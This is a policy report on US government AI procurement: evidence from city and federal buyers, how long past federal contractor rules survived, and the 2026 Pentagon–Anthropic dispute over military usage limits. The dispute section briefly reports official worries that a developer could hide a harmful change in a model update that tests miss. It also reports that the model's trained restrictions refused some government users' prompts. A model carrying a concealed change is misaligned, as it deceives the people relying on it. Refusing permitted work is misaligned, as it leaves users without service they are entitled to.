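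In *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues studied two lists of questions that governments use when buying AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. They discussed the lists with officials from Canada, Brazil and Singapore, and asked a Harvard research group to find ways to follow the Forum's list while defeating its purpose.

The closest federal counterpart is GAO's April 2026 review of AI purchasing. GAO interviewed officials and examined 13 purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. All the purchases predate M-25-22, so the review is better evidence of how prepared federal buyers were than of whether they followed the new rules.

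City employees often lacked the expertise to know what to ask sellers or how to interpret the replies. One privacy specialist could request a model's accuracy statistics but could not tell whether they were good. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers. Zick and colleagues explain why a checklist does not solve this. A tool that predicts reoffending might be equally accurate for black and white defendants, yet its errors might overstate the risk for black defendants and understate it for white defendants. A seller could truthfully report equal accuracy, and a buyer without training might accept that as proof of fairness.

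Federal officials described the same problem. Staff at Veterans Affairs told GAO they lacked the technical knowledge to set good criteria for choosing a system to help with benefits claims. All five agencies GAO interviewed reported a shortage of experts. GAO started with the problems most of the agencies had raised and then checked them with all five, which makes the agreement slightly weaker evidence. It still suggests that Energy's longer list of questions will help only if the department has people who can judge the answers.

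Many sellers refused cities' requests for basic information, often by claiming it was proprietary. They withheld accuracy figures by demographic group, and some would not say whether they would train models on city data. One city's policy required approval from AI reviewers before a purchase, so the city rejected a seller's product when the seller refused to share performance data. Reviewers elsewhere could not block a purchase, and their cities often bought the product anyway.

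Federal buyers told GAO more often about terms they had failed to secure than about sellers who refused terms. Officials on Maven, a military image-analysis programme, could not hold companies to weekly deliverables because the early contracts lacked clear requirements. They added performance measures to later contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the seller to test the tool after the award. The Army rejected one proposal because of a licence fee of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, not safety. Standard clauses could help buyers avoid leaving out terms they need, and officials at Veterans Affairs had asked for government-wide wording on information security.

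**Purchases that bypass the process.** City employees could often buy cheap AI tools with a purchasing card, without a solicitation or a negotiated contract. Other tools were free or donated, or came as new features in software the city already had. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal competitions. Their 19 interviews are evidence that these routes exist and matter, but they can't establish what share of purchases the routes account for.

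Zick and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. One city bought an AI camera study of parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood at a price too low to trigger the full purchasing process. A welfare agency bought case-management software without realising that AI would decide the order in which staff handled claims. In Brazil, government bodies build most of their AI themselves, so purchasing rules never apply to it.

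Some of the city findings apply to federal agencies more clearly than others. The shortage of expertise applies most clearly, because federal officials reported it themselves. Federal agencies also have the problem of AI arriving inside other products. GSA, for example, bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot it had not asked for.

The price loophole probably matters less for the main federal chatbot deals, because GSA negotiates agreements even for nearly free products such as xAI's, and those agreements can include terms. The federal government differs from cities most in its leverage. It is a much larger customer than any city, and GSA can put the same clause into contracts across the government. But a contracting officer who orders one product through a reseller may have little more leverage than a city.

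Federal agencies have also been slow to learn from one another. OMB told them to share knowledge about AI purchases through a GSA repository, but GAO found that, as of September 2025, Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA itself had no policies requiring staff to record lessons. In January 2023 Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting suicide risk without documenting why it had fallen short, although it was buying other tools for the same purpose. FEMA staff knew that a damage-assessment model confused different types of dwellings but did not write that down for colleagues using the same contract. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. Because so many officials are leaving, agencies that do not record what their buyers learned are likely to repeat mistakes.

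## What became of earlier rules for federal contractors

The AI purchasing rules have been through one change of president so far. One older rule for federal contractors lasted through ten changes of president before the eleventh ended it. The table covers eleven older rules. They are prominent cases, not a random sample, and several failed quickly.

| Rule | Legal form | Presidents | Fate | Likely reason |
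|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal employment and affirmative action (Executive Order 11246, 1965) | Executive order and Labor Department regulations | Johnson to Trump | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Growing opposition to affirmative action |
| Minimum wage of $10.10 (2014) | Executive order and regulations | Obama to Trump | President Trump narrowed it in 2018 and left it in place in 2025 | Low cost to most contractors |
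| Minimum wage of $15 (2021) | Executive order and regulations | Biden, Trump | President Trump revoked it in March 2025 | Change of party, higher cost |
| Disclosure of labour-law violations (2014) | Executive order and FAR rule | Obama, Trump | Congress cancelled the rule in March 2017 | Business opposition, late completion |
| Covid-19 vaccination (2021) | Executive order, guidance and class deviations | Biden | Courts blocked it; President Biden revoked it in May 2023 | Weak legal authority, end of the emergency |
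| Secure-software attestation (2022) | OMB memoranda | Biden, Trump | OMB rescinded it in January 2026 | Objections to paperwork |
| Protection of defence information (DFARS 252.204-7012, 2013) | Defence acquisition regulation, partly based on statute | Obama to Trump | In force | Obvious military need |
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) | Defence regulations | Trump, Biden, Trump | The Pentagon suspended its second phase in July 2026 | Pressure to cut acquisition rules |
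| Withholding 3% of payments to contractors (2006) | Statute | Bush, Obama | Congress repealed it in 2011, before it took effect | Opposition from contractors |
| Accessible technology (Section 508, strengthened in 1998) | Statute and regulations | Clinton to Trump | In force | Support in both parties |
| Ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment (Section 889, 2018) | Statute | Trump, Biden, Trump | In force | Concern about China in both parties |

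### The order that lasted 59 years

Presidents Roosevelt and Eisenhower had already told contractors not to discriminate in employment, according to Holland & Knight (2025). President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 added a duty to take "affirmative action". Contractors with at least 50 employees and a $50,000 contract had to write a yearly plan that compared their workforce with the people available to hire and set goals where women or minorities were under-represented. Johnson extended the order to cover sex in 1967, and President Obama extended it to sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014.

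Executive Order 11246 had a weak legal basis. It cited no particular statute, and neither did the Labor Department's rulemakings under it for nearly 50 years, according to the department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026).

Political support protected it better. In 1985 some of President Reagan's officials drafted a new order to end the numerical goals. The National Association of Manufacturers and many large employers, which had built personnel departments around the rules, opposed the change, and Reagan never signed it. This is close to what the theory of policy feedback predicts.

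The first Trump administration enforced the order too. In October 2020 the Labor Department announced record recoveries of $40.6 million for the 2019 fiscal year, according to a letter to the department from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2025). President Trump revoked the order on the second day of his second term, partly on the grounds that this would make contracting faster and cheaper (Federal Register, 2025). He had kept the order throughout his first term, so a change of party cannot fully explain the revocation. Between his two terms, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions, and opposition to diversity programmes became much more important to his supporters.

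The Labor Department considered the regulations void as soon as the order was revoked, because the order had been their only source of authority. It still went through the full procedure to remove them, with a proposal in July 2025, 917 public comments and a final rule that took effect on 26 October 2026. A notice-and-comment rule therefore gives a safeguard little protection if the rule's only authority is an executive order.

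National Nurses United, a union, argued that Congress had given the affirmative action rules statutory status by referring to them in a 1972 amendment to civil-rights law. The department replied that Congress doesn't authorise a programme merely by mentioning it. A court might disagree, but a president who revoked the 2020 order on trustworthy AI could make the same argument against Friedler and Selbst's suggestion that Congress "hardened" that order by citing it in the Advancing American AI Act.

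Two similar rules survived because Congress wrote them and the president could not revoke them. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires affirmative action for people with disabilities, and a 1974 law does the same for certain veterans. The office that enforced Johnson's order also enforces these. But the department can change details it set by regulation, and in July 2025 it proposed dropping its target for people with disabilities to make up 7% of a contractor's workforce.

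Federal contracts soon had a discrimination clause again. The president's March 2026 order added one aimed at diversity programmes. Its penalties are cancellation, suspension and debarment (a ban on further federal contracts), the same three that Johnson's order had used.

### Rules that ended sooner

President Obama set a minimum wage for contractors' workers in 2014, and President Biden set a higher one in 2021. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised them to $13.30 and $17.75 an hour. President Trump revoked Biden's order and left Obama's in place. Both were executive orders, so the different outcomes probably reflect cost. Many states already required more than $13.30.

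President Biden ordered the vaccine mandate for federal contractors in September 2021, and a federal judge in Georgia blocked it nationwide that December. Biden himself revoked the mandate in May 2023, after 20 months, most of them in litigation.

The disclosure rule shows that formal rulemaking does not guarantee that a safeguard will last. President Obama ordered companies bidding for large contracts to disclose their recent violations of labour law. The FAR Council took two years to turn this into a regulation, finishing in August 2016. Congress then cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house strike down a recent rule and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one. President Trump signed the resolution seven months after the rule came out. If GSA finishes its rulemaking on the AI clause late in 2028, the next Congress and president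 could cancel the rule the same way. The bar on similar rules would then make the clause harder to bring back than if GSA had never issued the rule.

### Secure software

The closest precedent for many AI safeguards is the rule on secure software, because it concerned how a company develops its product. In September 2022 OMB issued M-22-18, which told agencies to get signed statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a common form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. OMB rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum on 23 January 2026, so the form was mandatory for less than two years, including about a year under President Trump.

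Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB, in its new four-paragraph memorandum, criticized the earlier policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and for ignoring the risk from insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the attestation form, but each now decides what to ask for, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

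President Biden had directed officials to write the attestation process into the FAR, but the Trump administration withdrew that instruction before it rescinded the memoranda. Many in the industry took the withdrawal as a sign that the administration disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB's AI memoranda could be at a similar stage, since the FAR Council has not written their terms into the FAR.

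It is harder to say whether companies have kept up the practices. Steve Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group did not find the requirement especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard anyway. Such companies will probably keep up the practices, but that would not be a lasting effect of the requirement, because they didn't adopt them to satisfy OMB. The better test is what happened at weaker companies that improved in order to sign the form, but that is unknown.

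### Defence cybersecurity and the statutory rules

Defence clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect sensitive military information on their own computers and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It dates from 2013 and has applied under three presidents. Contractors largely vouched for their own compliance, but the Pentagon came to doubt their claims and developed the CMMC programme to check them. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due a year later, would have required many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor.

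The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, suspended the second phase in July 2026. Its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) directed contracting officers to amend open solicitations and to remove the requirements from existing contracts, either before the next option or at the next routine modification. Programmes may still ask for self-assessments, and the 2013 clause and its security standard still apply.

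So contractors must still have good security, but the plan for outsiders to check it did not survive. One case can't establish a pattern, but OMB's 2025 cuts to its AI purchasing terms are similar. The episode also shows that formal rulemaking gives a requirement little protection when an agency can suspend it with a class deviation. Contractors that had already paid for certificates, and the assessors who sell them, had good reason to want CMMC's second phase, but they did not save it.

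The ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment has been much more secure. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 stops agencies from buying certain products from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies. When the administration rewrote the FAR, it aimed to keep only provisions that were "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". The ban qualified because a statute requires it. An AI clause that no statute requires has to be judged essential to sound procurement, and officials may disagree about whether it is.

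Congress can also restrict exceptions in a way that a memorandum usually cannot. For nuclear and missile-defence missions, a related law lets the defence secretary waive the ban only case by case and for a single year, and the secretary must certify to Congress that the department is removing the equipment. Courts can still suspend a statutory rule. The same July document told contracting officers to stop applying a different ban to the Chinese company Alibaba because a judge in California had ordered a temporary waiver.

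Section 508 requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Its survival has never been in much doubt, but compliance is poor. GSA's 2023 government-wide assessment found that fewer than a third of agencies' most-viewed web pages and documents fully met the standard. The law has had some effect beyond the federal government. Software companies routinely publish accessibility reports using a template their trade association developed for federal sales, and universities and state governments now ask for the same reports.

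### How well legal form predicts survival

Three of the four rules still in force have at least some basis in statute, which fits the ranking of legal forms by how hard they are to reverse. Below the level of statute, the ranking is a rather poor predictor of how long rules last. One executive order lasted 59 years, while a formal FAR rule lasted seven months and the Pentagon's certification scheme ran for eight months before its suspension.

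Requirements set by statute have also failed. In 2006 Congress told government bodies to withhold 3% of most payments to contractors, to catch those that owed taxes. Contractors lobbied against the requirement, and Congress delayed it, then repealed it with votes from both parties before it took effect.

Bipartisan support may also help explain why statutes last. Congress mostly passes rules that have support in both parties, and that support might have kept the same rules alive in a weaker legal form. Comparing rules on the same subject helps separate the effect of legal form from that of political support. On employment, the 1973 disability law outlived Johnson's order. On wages, the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, which sets minimum pay on federal construction, is still in force, while the $15 order lasted less than four years. But disability is a less divisive subject than race, so politics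 could still account for some of the difference in the first comparison.

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower tracked executive orders issued from 1937 to 2013. She found that an order's survival depended both on its features at signing and on later political conditions, including how far the current president's views were from those of the president who signed it. This helps explain the history of a rule that required new service contractors to offer jobs to their predecessors' workers. President Clinton introduced it, Bush revoked it, Obama restored it, Trump revoked it, Biden restored it and Trump revoked it again.

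AI purchasing terms vary in the same way. A ban on training commercial models with agency data resembles the defence information clause, since any administration would want it. The principle of ideological neutrality looks more like the rule on service workers. Duties to test models or report incidents could resemble either, depending on whether politicians come to see them as ordinary quality control or as one party's view of AI.

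### The limit on presidential authority

A court can also end a contractor rule by deciding that the president had no power to make it. Presidents usually base these rules on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. It lets them set policies they consider necessary to carry out the Act, whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" system of federal buying.

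The leading case is AFL-CIO v. Kahn (1979). President Carter had tried to slow inflation by refusing large contracts to companies that exceeded his voluntary limits on wages and prices. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld his order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, between the limits and the purpose of the Act. Contractors that held down their prices would charge the government less. An appeals court had earlier used similar reasoning to uphold hiring goals in Philadelphia's construction trades. It argued that contractors could raise the government's costs and delay its projects by shutting out minority workers.

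Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996) added a second limit, that a purchasing rule can fail because it conflicts with another law, however closely it relates to efficiency. President Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. His lawyers argued that companies with stable labour relations were better contractors. The same appeals court struck down the order because federal labour law allows employers to hire permanent replacements, and the president could not use contracts to take that right away.

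The vaccine cases tightened the first limit. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish their work on time. Appeals courts in three regions rejected this argument. Judges worried that the same reasoning would let a president require contractors' employees to do almost anything that improved their health. The Fifth Circuit also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for policies of vast economic or political significance.

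Courts now disagree about how much power the Act gives the president. The Sixth and Ninth Circuits have held that the words "economical and efficient" only describe the Act's purpose and don't themselves give the president any power. The Ninth Circuit used that reading in Nebraska v. Su (2024) to rule against the order setting a $15 minimum wage for contractors. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits upheld the same order, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the Tenth Circuit's decision. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, so a challenge by a frontier developer could well begin in a court that reads the Act narrowly.

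The Labor Department set out the current administration's view when it removed the affirmative action regulations. It accepted that the Act lets the president ban discrimination in work done under federal contracts, but rejected conditions that reach a contractor's whole workforce, including people who never work on a federal project. It also thought agencies should enforce such conditions with purchasing remedies, such as ending the contract, and not use them to win back pay for employees.

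On this view, a duty to report malfunctions in the benefits agency's assistant is safe because it concerns the product the agency bought, and wrong answers cost the agency money. A duty to test every model the developer trains, including those it never sells to the government, would look more like the vaccine mandate.

Many useful safeguards fall between those two. A frontier developer usually trains one model, sells it to everybody, and does most of the training before any agency signs a contract. The developer could call a condition on training an attempt to regulate its whole business. The government could reply that training determines the quality of the product it is buying, and that a buyer of aircraft parts likewise cares how the factory makes them. The government's argument seems stronger where the condition addresses a fault that could affect the agency's own use.

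These cases limit the president's power under one Act. Congress can authorise more, and agencies are ordinarily free to specify what they want to buy. An order with weak legal authority can also last a long time. In 1979 the Supreme Court described the legal origins of Johnson's order as "somewhat obscure", and the order lasted for another 45 years.

### What firms did after a rule stopped applying to them

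Johnson's order also provides the best evidence on whether companies keep up a practice when they no longer have to. Companies win and lose federal contracts, so the duty to take affirmative action started and stopped in different years for different workplaces. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) used these changes to measure the duty's effect on the employment of Black workers.

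Miller used the workforce reports that larger employers file with the government each year, from 1978 to 2004. His main sample contained 36,030 workplaces belonging to 8,532 firms. The order began to apply to each workplace when its firm won a sizeable contract and later stopped applying, permanently as far as the data showed. He compared these workplaces with ones that never had a federal contract.

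Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend as in the comparison group. Five years after the first contract, the share had risen by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.5%. The share kept rising after the last contract ended, by about another 0.8 points in five years. Growth slowed from around 0.32 points a year to 0.17, but that was still about as fast as in the years after the first contract.

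Miller found two reasons to doubt that these firms were staying ready in the hope of winning another contract. Former contractors were about as likely to get a future contract as firms that had never had one, and the Black share kept growing to the same extent whether or not a firm won another.

He thinks the order pushed employers to invest in better ways of choosing staff, such as job tests, trained personnel specialists, and links with schools and employment agencies. Once they had paid for these, it made sense to keep using them. He acknowledges other possible explanations, such as employers changing their minds about Black applicants after hiring more of them.

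An earlier study by Fidan Ana Kurtulus found an effect of less than 0.1 points, which disappeared within four years. The Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* explains that she compared contractors with non-contractors, some of which were former contractors. If those firms were still hiring more Black workers because of the order, the comparison would hide much of its effect, so Miller's design seems better suited to the question.

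A later and more damaging study, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Contractor and Aramburu, 2023), linked federal contract data to census records on workers in 19 states from 2001 to 2014. It found that winning a contract changed the Black share of employees, which averaged 5.6%, by at most 0.1 percentage points, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. It found no clear effect on new hires or earnings either. The study also applied Miller's method to the type of data he had used. The effect was smaller for 1990 to 2004 than he had found for the longer period, and it disappeared for 2001 to 2014.

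The paper then looks for the reason. There was no effect even among companies that fell short of their targets and so had room to improve. Contracts just above the $50,000 threshold for a written plan had no more effect than those just below it. Audits made no difference, even when the agency chose the workplaces at random, according to the Census Bureau's 2022 version of the paper. Very few of the audited workplaces had a plan, although some were too small to need one. A Cambridge version of the paper (2022) describes a gap between "complying with the law as written" and making changes that affect who gets hired.

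Enforcement was light throughout. The agency reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces a year, and by 2001 it had debarred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972. About 60% of the debarred companies later regained their eligibility. Light enforcement may have been enough while companies still expected the rules to matter, but that is a guess. The data do show that the executive order remained fully in force for at least 14 years without any measurable effect on hiring.

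Miller's result is limited because the rule had stopped applying to particular firms but was still in force for their competitors. If a president had revoked it for everyone, the pressure on the whole labour market would have eased at once. A closer comparison is a 2012 study by Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal of police forces under court orders to hire more Black officers. After courts lifted the orders, the forces kept their gains but made no further progress.

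### Whether public purchasing changes private markets

A purchasing rule could also last by changing what other customers expect. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested this with LEED, a rating for environmentally friendly buildings that a non-profit launched in 1998. Some California cities required LEED for their own new buildings but not for private ones. Simcoe and Toffel examined whether private developers in those cities adopted it anyway.

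The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities with green policies tended to be larger and richer, so Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of them with 180 others of similar size and environmental attitudes, which they judged by the Toyota Prius's share of cars. Each year of having a policy was associated with about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, or about 30% of the average city's total of 7.4 over the whole period.

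That result is only suggestive, because the increase was still positive but no longer statistically significant in a comparison of the same cities before and after adoption. The evidence from neighbouring cities is stronger. In 80 cities that had no policy but bordered one that did, private registrations rose by about 12% of the average total for each year of the neighbour's policy, and the increase held up in the before-and-after comparison. Officials in those 80 cities also had no policy of their own that might have led them to favour green developers.

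In Simcoe and Toffel's explanation, developers were waiting for architects and builders who understood LEED, while these professionals were waiting for customers. City projects gave the professionals a reason to train. The number of accredited professionals rose faster in cities with a policy, and each group's growth encouraged the other's. The effect was no larger in greener cities, so the policies probably did more than make people aware of LEED. An earlier study that they cite, by Kenneth Corts, similarly found that more local filling stations began to sell ethanol where governments bought cars that could run on it.

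They advise caution in generalising to markets where the government buys a small share, the seller gains little directly, or standards are already mature. In the case they studied, government accounts for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair, green buildings earn higher rents, and LEED was still new. They also warn that if a rule sets a sharp threshold, suppliers may aim just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better.

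### What would have to be true for AI

Miller's finding would carry over to an AI safeguard only if the safeguard made companies invest in something that is expensive to start and worth keeping. Suppose the seller of the benefits assistant builds a system that detects wrong answers automatically, so that it can report them in time. If GSA dropped the clause, the seller would probably keep the system, since other customers also dislike wrong answers, but it would have much less reason to keep notifying the government. Similarly, model developers might keep a good testing team but stop writing up its results for agencies.

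The investment would also have to keep its value. A good hiring method can work for decades, but tests for one AI model may be too easy for the next, so a company would have to keep updating its 2026 tests for the practice to remain meaningful.

Companies would have to comply properly in the first place. The affirmative action plans eventually failed because employers could hold a contract without changing how they hired, and auditors rarely checked. A model card could fail in the same way if the vendor fills it with general statements. But companies may not need many years under a rule for it to have a lasting effect. Only about 35% of the workplaces in Miller's study were still contractors a year after first becoming contractors, although the effect lasted longer at those with more contracting experience.

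The LEED result depends on different conditions. AI testing resembles LEED in its early years, in that no standard has clearly won and both agencies and private buyers need independent people who can judge a model. If agencies all required one test, evaluators would have a reason to learn it, and private customers could then ask for it at little cost. But OMB has set no common test for its "unbiased AI" principles, and it has just replaced the common form for software security with whatever each agency prefers. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this as a move away from "one-size fits-all". The change may suit individual agencies, but it gives private buyers no common standard to adopt.

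Both studies also describe averages across many workplaces or cities. Only a few companies build frontier models, so one chief executive's decision could outweigh any general tendency. The employers in Miller's study did not face rivals who might gain a decisive lead by hiring carelessly, whereas AI developers often say that they must keep up with their competitors.

Procurement rules have one advantage when applied to AI rather than buildings. A developer that makes its model safer for an agency may make it safer for everyone, because all its customers use the same one, whereas a city can't improve a private office block just by building a better library. The advantage disappears if the developer makes a separate version for the government, because it can then meet the agency's conditions there and leave the version it sells to everyone else unchanged.

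## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

Most disputes over AI purchasing terms have been about safeguards that the government wanted from sellers. In early 2026, however, the Pentagon told Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, to drop two limits on military use from its terms. Anthropic refused, the government tried to exclude it from federal work, and the two sides are still in court.

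### The original terms

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and relies mainly on undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

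Anthropic safeguards the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave in certain ways, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring software was more limited. It gave prompts a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

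These two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude, so it might never have found out if an intelligence unit had broken them.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

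On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

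The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential. The Pentagon may have felt that it needed Claude. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*, which cites Bloomberg, Claude was then the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

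Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ban and the two designations

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

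Civilian agencies acted within days. GSA suspended Claude on its platform for agencies, the Treasury and State departments moved to end their use, and Veterans Affairs suspended access. If the benefits agency's assistant had run on Claude, the agency would have had to replace it because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance. One of Anthropic's partners did make such a switch, moving to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

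The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and ordered them to extend the ban to defence contracts. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead of the rarely used 2018 Act.

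The designations were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the label covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department later told the California court much the same about section 3252, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors could still use Claude for other work, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Even so, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company.

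### The government's reasons

The government mainly argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses force within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be awkward in a fast-moving operation, even with a cooperative supplier.

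The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the military very little. But terms such as "mass surveillance" are open to interpretation, and officials could reasonably object to debating their meaning with a company during an operation.

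One such misunderstanding had already occurred. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, but Michael cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

In a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that a new version can replace the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future update.

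The risk from updates is harder to dismiss, because tests may not find everything a developer has trained into a model. But that risk applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was trust.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave separate reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. A supplier is well placed to make this kind of claim because it knows how its product fails.

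Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully gather many pieces of information about Americans, then use AI to combine them on a scale that legislators never considered. He also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Outdated law is a serious objection to using legality as the only limit, but it is also a public policy question, and the Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress should settle it for every supplier.

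After the government acted, Anthropic's main complaint was retaliation. The company accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but objected to being barred from all federal work and labelled a security threat after criticising the government in public. The government's conduct gave this complaint some support. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract wording. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

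### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The California court temporarily blocked the government actions challenged there on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the section 4713 designation and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

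| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a covered technology product |
| Actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation | The exclusion under section 4713 |
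| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was a response to a refused contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The California court held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. Section 4713 does not use the word "adversary". Anthropic complains that under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of it, the government needs no evidence of hostility or bad motive.

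The courts also emphasised different facts. The California court stressed that the usage policy was only a contract term and that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit focused on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One case was apparently at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the commercial version refused some prompts in 2025. The California court gave that incident little weight because Anthropic had worked to fix the problem and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result.

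At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges seemed to think AI's unpredictability was reason enough for caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box". That reasoning would justify caution about any language model, so it cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

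The courts disagreed about the Constitution, and the different statutes do not explain why. On free speech, the California court was also reviewing the president's and Hegseth's public statements, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and "arrogance". It found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit focused on the exclusion itself and concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

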